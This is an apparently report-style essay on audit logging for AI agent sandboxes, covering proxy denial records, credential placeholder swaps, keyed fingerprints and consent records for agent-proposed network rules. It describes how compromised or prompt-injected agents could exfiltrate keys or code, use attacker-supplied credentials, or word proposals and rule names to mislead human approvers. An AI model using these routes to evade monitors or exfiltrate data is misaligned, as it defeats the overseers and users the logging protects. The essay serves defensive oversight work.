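In one record of a denied connection, `curl` tries to reach `httpbin.org` and the reason is `no matching policy`. Such denials are often harmless, for example when an agent needs a package server that is missing from the policy. NVIDIA recommends starting with a minimal policy and using the denied requests to find missing destinations. But a malicious package that contacts its author's server would produce the same reason, so the user has to identify the host before adding it. The host may also be in the policy already, because OpenShell's rules list programs as well as destinations. One of NVIDIA's sample error messages concerns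 a Node.js program, started by Claude, that was not on the list for the rule `allow_api`.

In another record, `curl` tries to reach 169.254.169.254 and is denied with the reason `resolves to always-blocked address`. On many cloud platforms this address belongs to a metadata service, which can give credentials to programs on the machine. OpenShell resolves a destination and checks its address after the policy has allowed the connection, so the check can also catch an approved name that leads to an internal address. An attacker who controls a domain can arrange this by changing the domain's DNS answer, which is called DNS rebinding. No network rule can permit the always-blocked addresses, so widening the policy would not help, and the user should find out why the program tried to reach the address. A connection to a private address on a company network is denied with a different reason, and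 an operator can approve it.

The last example is a POST request to `https://api.github.com/user/repos`, which would create a repository. The denial record includes the rule name `github_api` because that rule covers the host but permits only reading. The rule is too narrow if the user asked the agent to create a repository, but the request needs an explanation if the user asked it to summarize some code. This denial is also easy to overlook, because the connection succeeded and someone who searched only the network records would find an allowed connection to an approved host. The same happens in NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy*, where the proxy accepts the connection to GitHub before it refuses an attempt to open an issue.

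Searching records by the wording of the reason is unreliable because the same cause can be worded differently. In an older log line in NVIDIA's tutorial, the reason for a denial caused by a missing rule is `no matching network policy`. The denied record in the table has the same cause, but its reason is `transparent_tcp_policy_denied`, apparently because the connection reached the proxy by a different route.

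Docker Sandboxes, the microVM product described earlier, attaches a fixed code and an explanatory sentence to each denial. Docker lists different codes for destinations that a rule explicitly forbids and for unlisted destinations, which are refused by default. Other codes cover failures of the policy system, such as an expired cached policy. A sudden run of denials with the expired-policy code suggests a synchronization problem, while a run with the explicit-rule code suggests that a program keeps trying a forbidden destination.

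### What the proxy can observe at each layer

Before connecting, a program usually looks up a name's address in DNS. A record of the lookup shows the name but no port, and does not prove that a connection followed. Lookups can also carry data out, because a workload can put a stolen value into the name and the attacker's name server will receive it. Docker says that lookups in Docker Sandboxes go to an internal resolver that enforces the network policy. This should stop lookups of unapproved domains. OpenShell's network class includes DNS failures, with low severity.

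A program configured to use the proxy sends it a plain-text CONNECT request for a tunnel to a host and port. Other programs connect directly to an address, and a transparent proxy intercepts their traffic. It can often read the server's name from the client's opening TLS message, as Cloudflare's proxy does. The traffic after that message is encrypted, but a proxy that does not decrypt it can still record the host, the port and the amount of data.

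The host name in a tunnel request also doesn't prove which site the workload reached. After opening a tunnel to an approved name, a workload may be able to use the encrypted stream to request a different site served by the same hosting company. OpenShell decrypts ordinary HTTPS traffic by default. It then requires the host in the request to match the destination of the connection, even where the policy sets no limits on methods and paths.

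Decryption exposes the method and path, which usually distinguish reading from writing. An operator can record requests without restricting them by turning on HTTP inspection for a destination and allowing full access to it. But in GraphQL, a query language for web services, a harmless query and a deletion can both be POST requests to `/graphql` that differ only in the body. OpenShell can parse the body and apply rules to the type of operation and the fields it requests.

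WebSocket connections, which carry a stream of messages after one HTTP request, are another difficult case. An optional filter in OpenShell can inspect text messages from the client, but binary messages pass through uninspected. When this happens, OpenShell writes an event with the state `unsupported_message_type`, so an investigator can tell uninspected traffic from traffic that the filter examined and approved.

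### The price of decryption

HTTPS is designed to prevent intermediaries from reading traffic, so the proxy has to impersonate the outside service to read it. A client accepts a server's certificate if a certificate authority the client trusts has signed it. The proxy therefore creates its own authority, installs it in the guest as trusted, and signs a certificate in the name of each service the guest contacts.

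OpenShell creates one certificate authority for each sandbox at startup and sets environment variables such as `SSL_CERT_FILE` and `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` so that common tools trust it. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a similar design in which the authority's private key stays in a process outside the sandbox. Anyone who obtained such a key could impersonate any website to the guest that trusts it. Because each sandbox has its own authority, stealing one key would not expose the other sandboxes.

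Programs that ignore these settings and use their own list of trusted authorities will refuse to connect. Decryption also fails when the service requires the client to prove its identity with a certificate, because the proxy does not have the client's private key. OpenShell's `tls: skip` setting turns off decryption for such a destination, but the proxy then cannot replace a placeholder with a real credential or inspect individual requests. OpenShell requires an explicit exception before it relays uninspected traffic to a destination that uses managed credentials.

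The other drawback is that the proxy handles everything in plain text, including source code, prompts to the model provider and any personal data in them. Only the proxy can check the outside service's real certificate, because the guest receives a substitute. Docker's audit records contain only metadata, including the path without its query string.

### How one request becomes several records

The number of records in a log is a poor measure of the number of requests. Suppose a guest opens one connection to GitHub and sends two requests over it. The policy permits both, but a content filter fails while it is checking the second, so the proxy refuses that request. OpenShell could then produce records like these, with invented request IDs:

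| Record | Class | Action | Request ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection opened | Network Activity | Allowed | None |
| GET permitted by policy | HTTP Activity | Allowed | A |
| POST permitted by policy | HTTP Activity | Allowed | B |
| POST refused after filter failure | HTTP Activity | Denied | B |
| Report of filter failure | Detection Finding | Denied | B |

The guest sent two requests and the proxy refused one, but the log contains three HTTP records and two denial records. NVIDIA advises operators to group records by correlation ID (`metadata.correlation_uid`) and then select the record of the control they want to count. A separate field numbers each request's records from 1 in the order OpenShell wrote them.

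The ID covers only HTTP requests that the proxy inspects. When the proxy relays an encrypted tunnel without reading it, the investigator can count connections but not the requests inside them. WebSocket messages do not inherit the ID of the request that opened the connection.

When the policy requires checks on both the connection and the HTTP request, Docker writes a separate record for each. Its published schema has an ID for the event, an ID for the run of the background program that wrote it, and an ID that links an approval request to its answer. None of the listed fields links a connection to the HTTP requests made over it, so an investigator has to match them by sandbox, host, port and time.

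An agent that is denied a connection may retry the same command ten times, producing ten requests that have different IDs but the same cause. Grouping denials by program and destination as well as by request ID makes these loops easier to recognize.

### Audit-only enforcement

Many policy systems can log violations without blocking them, so operators can test new rules before they interrupt anyone's work. OpenShell does this by default for rules about HTTP requests. It still blocks connections to unlisted hosts, but a request that breaks a method or path rule goes through unless the operator sets `enforcement: enforce`.

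OpenShell's documented default, which is to log a policy violation but still forward the request, is easy to miss. A sample policy in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* gives several programs read-only access to GitHub and to npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. The GitHub entry sets enforcement explicitly, but the npm entry does not. Publishing a package to npm uses a PUT request, which read-only access does not permit. If the default applies to the npm entry, OpenShell would log the PUT request and forward it anyway.

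In audit mode, the proxy forwards requests that break the rules, and the records of these requests can mislead a reader. NVIDIA gives the field values for one such case, a request that the proxy could not evaluate. The action is `Other` and the disposition is `Allowed`, because the request proceeds. An ordinary violation presumably gets the same disposition, since NVIDIA uses `Denied` for refusals. If so, a search for denied requests would return nothing, however often the agent broke the rules.

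Docker handles audit mode differently, recording the policy's decision and the enforcement mode in separate fields, so a record can combine a decision to deny with the mode `audit`. A reader who looked only at the decision might assume that Docker had blocked the request. One of Docker's sample records has this combination, but the accompanying text describes the request as blocked. This may be because the mode applies only to the organization's policy, while the rule in the sample came from the user's local policy. To be sure what happened, an investigator would want a record of the outcome, and Docker's schema includes a type for the outcome of a network action.

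A clearer design records the rule's result and the proxy's behaviour in adjacent fields. Varnish Software does this with the fields `action` and `enforced_action` in the log of a tool that controls package downloads. An agent's proxy could easily do the same.

### Connection logs in other products

Docker Sandboxes has two logs with different purposes. The command `sbx policy log` prints one of them, a summary for live debugging with one line per sandbox and host. In an example from Docker's *Monitoring policies*, a sandbox has contacted `api.anthropic.com` 42 times, most recently at 10:15:23. The summary does not show when the other 41 requests happened, so a burst in the middle of the night would look the same as steady use through the day.

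One column of the summary shows the route each request took, and therefore whether the proxy could have added a credential. The value `browser-open` means that a program in the guest asked to open an address in the host's browser. Docker checks the policy before opening the page, but the browser then makes the requests from outside the guest. This route deserves attention because an address can carry data out of the guest in its path or query.

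According to Docker's *Audit logs*, the fuller audit records are available only to developers who have a governance licence and work under an organization's enforced policy, and the records cover sandboxes on developers' own machines but not those in Docker's cloud. A developer working alone has only the summary.

Cloudflare lets operators write their own logging code. The code runs in an outbound Worker, a small program outside the sandbox but on the same machine, which receives each web request and can change, refuse or log it. Cloudflare's sample code refuses everything except GET requests and logs the method and address of each refusal. The sample code does not itself log permitted GET requests, although they can carry stolen data in their addresses. Cloudflare's dashboard separately displays outbound requests. Operators can add any fields they need, but two companies using the same product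 may have logs with little in common.

Simpler tools record less. According to its source code on docs.rs, nono's proxy logs its mode and the host, port, method and decision for an allowed request. OpenAI's Codex blocks network access in its default profile, so the commands it runs under that profile make no allowed connections to record.

| Information | OpenShell | Docker audit record | Docker summary | Cloudflare sample code |
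|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling program | Path and process ID | Name of the agent, if known | No | No |
| Destination | Host and port, sometimes address | Host and port | Host | Full web address |
| Method and path | For inspected requests | If the policy checks each request | No | For refused requests |
| Matching rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reason for denial | Text | Code and text | Sometimes | No |
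| ID shared by related records | For inspected requests | For approvals | No | No |
| Bytes transferred | Only for filtered WebSocket messages | No | No | No |

The lack of byte counts is a significant gap. A permitted POST request of two kilobytes and another of 200 megabytes can have the same program, host, method and path, but the larger one is much more likely to be an upload of the whole project. OpenShell's published examples show sizes only for WebSocket messages that pass through a filter. One event records 128 bytes before the filter's changes and 96 after. A record written when a connection opens cannot include the total, because no data has moved yet, so the proxy would have to write another record when the connection closes, and perhaps at intervals while a long one remains open.

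### Choosing fields for a connection record

Allowed connections normally have the lowest severity, so a log that gives full detail only for denials would contain the least detail about misuse that the policy allows. Records of allowed connections should therefore also include the fields below, except for the reason code.

| Importance | Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Time, workspace and session | Places the connection in a particular run |
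| Necessary | Destination name and port | Identifies the service the program asked for |
| Necessary | Decision, and whether the proxy enforced it | Separates a blocked request from a logged violation |
| Necessary | Matching rule and policy version | Explains why the proxy allowed the connection |
| Necessary | Reason code for a denial | Separates a missing rule from a forbidden address or method |
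| Necessary | Request ID, where the proxy inspects requests | Prevents double counting |
| Useful | Calling program and process ID | Narrows the search for the source, though an interpreter may hide the script |
| Useful | Resolved address | Can reveal an approved name that leads somewhere unexpected |
| Useful | Method and path | Usually separates reading from writing, but requires decryption |
| Useful | Bytes sent and received | Can reveal a large upload to a permitted service |
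| Risky | Query string | May contain tokens or private search terms |
| Risky | Command line | May contain passwords, and the workload chooses the text |
| Risky | Request headers and bodies | May contain credentials, source code and prompts |

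## Records of credential swaps

A connection record does not show whether the proxy added a credential. Two GET requests to `api.github.com` can look the same in the log even if one was anonymous and the other carried the user's token. The host must record each credential swap to tell them apart.

### Swapping a bearer token

A bearer token is a credential that works for anyone who holds it. A program usually sends it in the `Authorization` header of a web request, after the word `Bearer`. The service requires no other proof, so the token is easy to steal, but the proxy can also swap it easily by replacing one string with another.

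Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* documents the swap for Hermes, an agent that can run its commands in a Docker container. The proxy, an open-source program called iron-proxy, runs on the host. During setup, Hermes creates a placeholder for each of the user's keys and puts it in the guest under the usual variable name, such as `OPENROUTER_API_KEY`. A request to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many language models, then takes these steps:

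1. A program in the guest reads the variable and sends a request with the placeholder in the `Authorization` header.
2. iron-proxy checks that the policy allows `openrouter.ai` and decrypts the request.
3. It finds the placeholder in the header and looks up the matching key.
4. It puts the real key in the header, encrypts the request again and sends it to OpenRouter.
5. It logs the request.

Other proxies choose the credential by destination. Docker's proxy looks up the credential for the requested service and overwrites the authentication header, according to *Manage credentials*. The guest holds only a fixed value such as `proxy-managed`. Cloudflare's sample code uses no placeholder and adds a header to every request for a given host. With either method, any program in the guest that contacts the service may have the credential added to its requests, even if it never read the variable,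 and the log has no unique placeholder to record.

Some services expect the credential outside the headers. Telegram puts it in the URL path. ironsh's *iron-proxy* (2026) describes a setting that extends the search to the path. With this setting, the log has to keep the path as the workload sent it, because the path contains the real token after the swap. Earendil Works, which publishes a sandbox library, warns developers about logging headers or URLs from custom code, because that code may run after the swap.

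### SSH keys, OAuth tokens and signed requests

An SSH client never sends the private key to the server. To log in, the client signs data unique to the connection, and the server checks the signature with the public key. When Docker forwards the user's SSH agent, a process in the guest sends this data to the host and gets back a signature. The data for a login includes the account name but not the server's name, although newer versions of OpenSSH can pass the server's public key to the agent. The host may therefore need the connection record to identify the server.

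A login signature with no matching SSH connection from the guest is suspicious. An attacker can connect to a server from another machine, pass the data to be signed through the guest to the user's SSH agent, and log in to the user's account with the resulting signature. The private key never has to leave the host.

OAuth, a common system for granting programs access to accounts, uses access tokens that expire and refresh tokens that can obtain new ones. In Docker's version, the user signs in on the host and the proxy refreshes the tokens. The proxy still swaps a header on each use, but the real value keeps changing. The real token ends up in the guest if Docker's `passthrough: true` is set or if the user logs in from inside a third-party agent's sandbox. The log should mark such a token as exposed, because the workload can copy it and an attacker can then use it without going through the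 proxy.

Requests to Amazon's cloud platform AWS usually contain no secret to replace. The client uses a secret key to calculate a signature over the method, path, some headers and a hash of the body, then sends the signature with a non-secret key ID. A signature made with a placeholder would be invalid. Nous Research therefore lists AWS keys, along with Google service-account files, as credentials its proxy does not cover, and warns that a guest with these credentials holds the real ones.

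A more capable proxy could discard the guest's signature and sign the request again with the real key. Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes another option, temporary AWS credentials tagged with the agent's identity. If the host gives these credentials to the guest, only AWS can record every use until they expire.

| Credential | Event to record | Details specific to the event |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | Swap | Credential name and version, placeholder ID, location in the request |
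| SSH key | Signature request | Public key, purpose (such as a login or a Git commit), account name, whether the agent signed |
| OAuth token | Refresh, then a swap for each use | Service that issued the token, new version, expiry time |
| AWS key kept on the host | Request signed by the proxy | Key ID, AWS service and region |
| Temporary AWS credentials given to the guest | Credential issued | Key ID, role, expiry time |

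### Four outcomes for a placeholder

A request can contain a placeholder for good or bad reasons. *Sandboxes that lie about their secrets*, a blog post from the developers of the microVM sandbox microsandbox, describes four situations that call for different responses.

The sandbox usually replaces a placeholder credential with the real one, for example when an agent calls OpenAI with the placeholder for its OpenAI key. microsandbox's *Secrets* explains that the sandbox first checks the destination against the DNS lookup and TLS identity it observed.

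The second response is to pass the placeholder through unchanged. For example, a monitoring tool in the guest may upload a trace of the session that includes earlier request headers. The upload should succeed, but replacing the placeholders would put the user's real keys in the stored trace. Novita AI substitutes placeholders only in the headers of HTTPS requests and forwards placeholders in request bodies unchanged.

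The proxy can also block the request. In microsandbox's example, a prompt injection causes the agent to send its OpenAI key to an unknown domain. The guest has only a placeholder for the key, but the default placeholder, `$MSB_OPENAI_API_KEY`, includes the variable's name. Blocking the request keeps the attacker from learning which credentials the workspace can use.

The most drastic response is to stop the sandbox. Suppose an installation script tries to send the placeholder for an npm publishing token to an unknown host while the sandbox is building a software release. Blocking the request protects the token, but the script may already have altered the release, so the developer should discard that release. The host should save a copy of the stopped guest's disk before deleting the guest, because the disk may contain the script.

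All four outcomes need a record. Pass-through is the easiest to overlook, because the request succeeds and looks normal in a connection log.

### A placeholder sent to the wrong host

A placeholder in the `Authorization` header of a request to an unknown host is much stronger evidence of misuse than a denied connection alone, which often has an innocent cause such as a missing rule. The placeholder's only purpose is to authenticate to its own service. The main innocent explanation is a configuration mistake, such as a developer pointing an OpenAI client at another company's server and forgetting to change the key.

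A placeholder in a request body is weaker evidence. If the agent runs `printenv` to list its environment variables, the output becomes part of its conversation, and the next request to the model provider may contain every placeholder in the guest. The record should therefore include both the destination and the placeholder's location in the request.

Random placeholders make better evidence than predictable ones. microsandbox uses predictable names, such as `$MSB_OPENAI_API_KEY`, so that a person reading a log can tell which credential each one represents, but the same text could also come from a manual or a test file. For credentials outside its standard services, Docker can generate a placeholder that starts with `sbx-cs-` and ends in random characters. If each workspace has its own random placeholder, the host can recognize one that turns up in another workspace's traffic.

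A search for a placeholder's exact string misses encoded copies. In dvergr, a small open-source project, programs in the sandbox read some credentials already encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as plain text, because the substitution would fail if a program encoded the placeholder itself. A thief could encode a placeholder on purpose, so finding no misplaced placeholders does not show that nothing left the guest.

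The order of checks also affects what the log records. In iron-proxy's sample configuration, the proxy checks the destination before it searches for placeholders. If it refuses the destination, it presumably never searches the request, and the log shows an ordinary denial even if the request contained a placeholder. A proxy could record the placeholder by decrypting and searching the request before refusing the connection. The request would not leave the host, because the guest's encrypted connection ends at the proxy.

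### What a swap record should contain

The following example uses invented values for a request that deletes a GitHub repository. The time, workspace, session and correlation ID are the same as in other records.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Credential name and version | `github-work`, version 3 |
| Keyed fingerprint of the credential | `9f2c41d07be6a835` |
| Placeholder ID and location | `ph-17`, `Authorization` header |
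| Destination | `api.github.com`, port 443 |
| Method and path | DELETE `/repos/acme/old-site` |
| Authorizing rule and policy version | `github_write`, version 12 |
| Outcome | Substituted |
| Service's response status | 204 |

Each record needs the credential's version because a credential can keep its name when its value changes, and products differ in how soon they use the new value. E2B, which runs sandboxes for agents, looks up the current value for each request, and Cloudflare (2026) also uses a changed secret from the next request. Docker keeps a service credential fetched from a password manager for 55 minutes by default. If it fetched a token at 13:50 and the user replaced it at 14:00, the proxy could keep inserting the old one until 14:45. Hermes fetches keys from the password manager Bitwarden only when its proxy starts, so an old key could stay in use for weeks.

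The record should contain an ID for the placeholder, not the placeholder itself. A placeholder is useless elsewhere, but it works for anyone who can reach the proxy. According to Nous Research, other containers on Docker's default network can reach the Hermes proxy on Linux, although their requests still need a valid placeholder. If the log contained placeholders, a container that could read it could make requests the proxy would accept.

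The authorizing rule shows why the proxy inserted the credential, and in some products it points to the user's earlier approval. The response status records how the service responded. A 204 here means GitHub accepted the deletion, while a 401 would suggest the token had expired or someone had revoked it.

### Keyed fingerprints

The log should never contain the real secret, but an investigator may still need to know whether a particular secret was used. For example, if a user finds an old token in a public repository, the log should help show whether the proxy ever inserted it. The credential's name is not enough to identify the token, because the user may have stored several tokens under the same name.

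Storing a hash of a secret in the log does not protect the secret if it is guessable. A six-digit PIN, for example, has only 1,000,000 possible values, and an ordinary laptop can hash all of them within seconds. Anyone who reads the log can compare the results with the stored hash and recover the PIN. The same attack works on common passwords. Adding a random value, called a salt, to the secret before hashing and storing it beside the hash prevents the attacker from preparing the hashes in advance but does not stop the guessing.

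A keyed fingerprint prevents this by mixing in a second secret. The standard construction is HMAC:

HMAC(k, s) = H((k ⊕ a) ‖ H((k ⊕ b) ‖ s))

Here s is the credential, k is the fingerprint key padded to a fixed length, and a and b are public constants. H and ‖ mean the same as in a hash chain, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. The same credential and key always give the same fingerprint. Someone who has the log but not the key cannot test a guess at the credential, because every wrong key would give a different result. The host must therefore store the key apart from the log.

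HashiCorp Vault, a widely used server for storing secrets, has long used this method in its audit log. It applies HMAC-SHA256 to most text values in requests and responses before writing them. Deckhouse documents the same approach for Stronghold, its Vault-compatible product. An investigator who already has a secret can ask the server for its fingerprint and search the log for a match.

Deckhouse notes that the hashing applies mainly to text, so numbers and true-or-false values may remain readable. A PIN stored as a number could appear in the log in full. Each log destination has its own secret salt, which serves as the key. Once an administrator disables the destination, nobody can match its old fingerprints. The boundary proxy should therefore keep each old fingerprint key for as long as it keeps the records made with that key. Using one key for all workspaces on a host would let the user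 see when two of them share a credential.

### Authentication events in OpenShell

OpenShell's gateway also records when it accepts or rejects the credentials that people and sandboxes use to log in to OpenShell itself. According to NVIDIA, each rejection event includes the login method and the reason. Events for missing or expired credentials have low severity, while those for invalid signatures or unknown identities have medium severity.

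The gateway logs a successful login only when it first accepts a credential, and again if the credential is still in use an hour later. It treats a refreshed token as a new credential. Leaving out the other requests keeps the sandboxes' routine activity from filling the log, but the number of successful logins does not show how often a credential was used.

The gateway's authentication events never include the credential, any other request headers or the text of verification errors. NVIDIA does not explain why it omits the error text, but a detailed message could repeat part of the credential. The reason category, such as `expired_credential`, is enough for most investigations.

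OpenShell treats some uses of a valid credential as evidence of theft. If someone uses one sandbox's credential to request access to another sandbox, the gateway refuses and raises a high-severity alert. NVIDIA says OpenShell's own software never uses a sandbox's credential this way, so normal operation should not trigger the alert, just as it should not produce a misplaced placeholder.

### What current products log about the swap

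iron-proxy has the most explicit record. In ironsh's sample entry, the proxy allows a GET request to `httpbin.org/headers` and receives status 200. The entry includes the name of the secret, `OPENAI_API_KEY`, and its location, the `Authorization` header. It does not include the secret's version or a fingerprint.

The sample also shows how a successful status could hide a leaked key. The `/headers` page of httpbin.org, a site for testing web software, returns the headers it receives. If the demonstration used a real key and nothing filtered the response, the key would reach the guest even though the log showed a normal swap. BoxLite, another sandbox product, tells developers to use only fake tokens with such a service. Novita AI's proxy tries to find real values in responses and change them back to placeholders. Such a proxy should record each replacement, because it means a service has sent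 back a working credential.

Hermes currently uses version 0.39 of iron-proxy, which writes its request records to `iron-proxy.log`. Hermes also creates an empty `audit.log` for future use, but Nous Research warns against pointing monitoring tools at it yet.

Docker's audit schema has event types for connections, web requests and file access, but none for inserting a credential or signing with an SSH key. Docker announced its cloud-based audit logs as covering policy decisions and session events. A user can see that the policy allowed a request to GitHub and infer that the proxy added the token, but no audit record confirms that the token was added.

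Cloudflare's sample code for inserting credentials logs nothing about the credential. An operator could log the secret's name and the sandbox's ID with one more line of code.

OpenShell's documentation lists a record type for grants of new tokens but none for swaps of fixed placeholders. Optional performance traces include a credential stage, which shows that this step ran and how long it took. According to NVIDIA's security guide, OpenShell also restricts each placeholder to certain hosts, ports and paths. If a request fails this check early, its log record includes the method but omits other details.

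### Joining a swap to GitHub's log

An outside service's log can reveal uses of a credential that bypassed the proxy. GitHub's audit log for enterprise customers can include the account, the action, the network address and a SHA-256 hash of the access token. Plain hashing is safe here because GitHub's tokens are long random strings that nobody could guess. The following records are invented:

| Log | Time | Action | Credential | Network address |
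|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security timeline | 14:02:11 | DELETE `/repos/acme/old-site`, status 204 | `github-work`, version 3 | Not recorded |
| GitHub | 14:02:12 | Deletion of `acme/old-site` | Token hash beginning `Qm7x` | 203.0.113.8 |
| GitHub | 16:40:55 | Deletion of `acme/billing` | Token hash beginning `Qm7x` | 198.51.100.77 |

The investigator first has to check that both logs refer to the same token. The timeline's fingerprint uses a secret key, so it will not match GitHub's hash. But the host still has the token, so it can compute the token's plain SHA-256 hash and compare that with GitHub's.

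The first deletion appears in both logs with the same repository and nearly the same time, so it almost certainly came from the workspace. The second deletion came from a different address and has no swap in the timeline, so someone used the token without going through this proxy. The user may have deleted the repository from another computer, or an attacker may have the real token. If an attacker has it, stopping the workspace would not help, and the user should revoke the token.

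Looking for each swap in the service's log is less useful than the reverse, because many services log changes but not ordinary reads. A swap for a GET request may have no matching entry in GitHub's log even if nothing went wrong.

Matching records by a shared request ID would be more reliable than matching them by time. iron-proxy can copy a request ID from the headers into its log, but a program in the guest may have chosen that ID. GitHub returns its own request ID with each response, which a proxy could record. Separate credentials for each workspace would also help. With tagged temporary credentials like those Lens describes, AWS's log can connect an action to a particular agent even when several agents work for the same user.

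### Permitted misuse and credentials from elsewhere

A swap record proves that the proxy inserted a credential, but not that the user wanted the request. If an agent deletes a site, the record would be the same whether the user asked for the deletion or instructions in a malicious file caused it.

A request can also carry a credential that the host never issued. For example, an attacker can hide an API key for their own account in a file and instruct the agent to use it to upload the project. If the upload goes to a service that the policy allows, the connection looks normal. The proxy finds no placeholder to swap, and the data ends up in the attacker's account.

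iron-proxy's `require` setting rejects requests to a chosen host unless they contain the placeholder. This stops the simplest version of the attack, but ironsh describes a check for the presence of the placeholder, not for the absence of other credentials. A request might include the placeholder in one header and the attacker's key in another that the service also accepts. Docker's method of overwriting the authentication header would replace an attacker's key in that header, though possibly not one elsewhere in the request.

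When the proxy finds an unfamiliar value in a header that normally carries credentials, it can log the header's name, the destination and a keyed fingerprint of the value. It can do this only for traffic that it decrypts. If the same unknown fingerprint appears in several workspaces, the agents in them may all have read the same malicious file.

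## Records of consent decisions

A swap record can name the rule that authorized a credential, but that rule may have been added mid-session because someone agreed to it. An investigator needs a record of what that person was asked, as well as their answer, to know what they agreed to. OpenShell's policy advisor, which lets an agent request changes to its own network policy, shows how much there is to record.

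### From a denied request to a decision

The policy advisor is off by default. According to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, turning it on puts a file of instructions for the agent in the sandbox and starts a small web service there, `http://policy.local`. NVIDIA's sample proposal is for `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, to update the documentation in a repository. Such a request goes through six steps:

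1. `gh` sends a PUT request to GitHub, and the policy denies it.
2. OpenShell returns a 403 error that lists the host, port, program, method, path and missing rule, and points the agent to the instructions.
3. The agent reads the instructions and the current policy. It can also read recent denials from the log, from which OpenShell first removes the query strings.
4. The agent writes a proposed rule and sends it to `policy.local` with a sentence about its purpose.
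5. OpenShell's gateway stores the proposal as a pending draft.
6. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the draft while the agent waits.

After an approval, OpenShell loads the new rule and the agent can retry the request. After a rejection, the agent receives the developer's reason and can draft a narrower rule. According to NVIDIA, the sandbox's log records the denial, `CONFIG:PROPOSED`, then `CONFIG:APPROVED` or `CONFIG:REJECTED`, `CONFIG:LOADED` when the policy changes, and the allowed request if the retry works.

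An incomplete set of these events can be confusing, as shown by a run published with a draft change to OpenShell from May 2026, *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop* (zredlined, 2026). An agent tried to write a file to GitHub and was refused. Four seconds later it proposed a rule, the new policy loaded after another six seconds, and the write then succeeded. The demonstration script approved the rule with no person involved, but the printed trace, which may be an extract, has no approval event. The record of the successful write lists the matching rule as `github_api_readonly`. Anyone who had only this trace would see a read-only rule permitting a write and could not tell who had allowed it.

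### Text written by the agent

An agent that writes a proposal chooses the explanation, the rule's name and the rule itself. NVIDIA calls the structured rule the "approval contract" and treats the explanation as supporting context, because the two may not match. In NVIDIA's sample, the explanation mentions documentation and the rule permits PUT requests only below the `docs/` folder. A compromised agent could keep the explanation and change the path to cover the whole repository. OpenShell would enforce the rule, so a developer who approved the proposal after reading only the explanation would give the agent write access to all of it.

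The rule may also be wider than the request that led to it. A denied request might concern one file, while the sample rule covers every file below `docs/`. If the consent record linked to the denial, which OpenShell observed directly, a reviewer could see how much the agent had widened the rule. OpenShell can also draft rules without the agent by grouping denials by host, port and program. These drafts contain no persuasive explanation, but the workload can still influence them through the requests it makes.

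The rule's name is a less obvious risk. Connection records show which rule matched, and a reader would normally assume that the policy's author chose its name. If the rule came from an approved proposal, the agent may have chosen it. The draft change reserves names beginning with `_provider_` for OpenShell's own rules, but an agent could presumably still name its rule `approved_by_security`.

Anthropic faced the same problem when it built auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, a classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action, replaces the person answering prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's prose, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic included the prose and the tools' results, the classifier did worse on a test set of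 actions that went beyond the user's instructions. Hiding the agent's explanation from a human reviewer is less practical, because the reviewer may need it to understand a rule. The approval screen can show the rule first and label the explanation as the agent's.

### Fields of a consent record

The table uses invented values for a request like NVIDIA's sample. The last column shows which fields a reviewer can rely on if the host is sound.

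| Field | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Request ID and related denial | `C-481`, after denial `D-2207` | Host |
| Program that made the denied request | `/usr/bin/gh`, process 311 | Host, though the workload may control what the program does |
| Access requested | PUT to `api.github.com`, `/repos/acme/site/contents/docs/**` | Agent |
| Explanation | "Correct the installation guide" | Agent |
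| Text and options shown | Copy of the prompt; approve, reject or edit | Host, with the agent's text inside |
| Who answered, and how the host identified them | `maria`, fingerprint reader | Host |
| Answer and times | Shown at 14:06:12, approved at 14:06:40 | Host |
| Scope and expiry | All matching requests until 18:00 | The person, or a default set by the host |
| Policy change | Version 12 to version 13 | Host |
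| Revocation | 16:30, by `maria`, creating version 14 | Host |

The record should include the options shown to the person, because they could choose only from those. In Inspect, a framework for testing AI models, a human approver can by default approve a tool call, reject it or terminate the run, according to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*. The operator can change this list. Someone who could only approve or terminate might approve an action they would otherwise have rejected.

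Some tools let the person change a request before approving it, and the record then needs both the original and the changed version. ShoreGuard's *Approval Flow* describes a separate web console for OpenShell in which a reviewer can narrow a rule before approving it. The reviewer can also approve all pending rules at once. If one click approves ten rules, their records should share an ID, or someone reading the log might take them for ten separate decisions.

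An account name alone is weak evidence of who answered a consent request. A developer approves an OpenShell proposal with a command on the host, and any program running under the developer's account could probably run the same command. A record with only the account name would look the same whether the developer, a script or malware ran it. The log should therefore also record whether the answer came through a screen, a command or a web console, and whether the host checked a fingerprint or password at that moment.

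ISO/IEC TS 27560, a technical specification published in 2023, sets out an information structure for recording a person's consent to the processing of personal data. Much of its approach also applies to agent audit logs, which should preserve the notice the person saw, the purpose and the period, and include any withdrawal as a new event without overwriting the original consent.

In privacy practice, an identifiable organization asks for consent and is accountable for what it then does with the data, whereas in a workspace the request comes from the untrusted workload. The person who responds may also be deciding for others, since a developer who approves an upload could expose an employer's code or a customer's records. Revoking the approval would stop later uploads but would not recover a file already sent.

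### Timeouts and automatic answers

An agent using the policy advisor can stop waiting before anyone answers its proposal. NVIDIA's documentation describes a time limit on the agent's wait but none on the proposal, so a developer could presumably approve the proposal the next morning, after the agent had finished the task another way. The sandbox would then have a permission nobody needed. The record should distinguish between an agent that stopped waiting, a request that expired and a refusal.

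The draft change to OpenShell would let the gateway approve some proposals by itself, if the operator turns this on. A prover, a program that works out what a policy permits, compares the policy with and without the new rule. zredlined lists four findings that would send a proposal to a person:

- The rule reaches the link-local address range, which includes cloud metadata services.
- A program gains access to a host for which the sandbox has a credential.
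- A program that already has such access can use a new HTTP method.
- A program whose traffic the proxy cannot inspect can reach a host for which the sandbox has a credential.

If the prover finds none of these, the gateway approves the rule in about a second. The list does not include sending data to a new host without a credential, and the draft's tests check that the gateway approves such access. A compromised agent could apparently get automatic approval to upload source code to an unfamiliar server.

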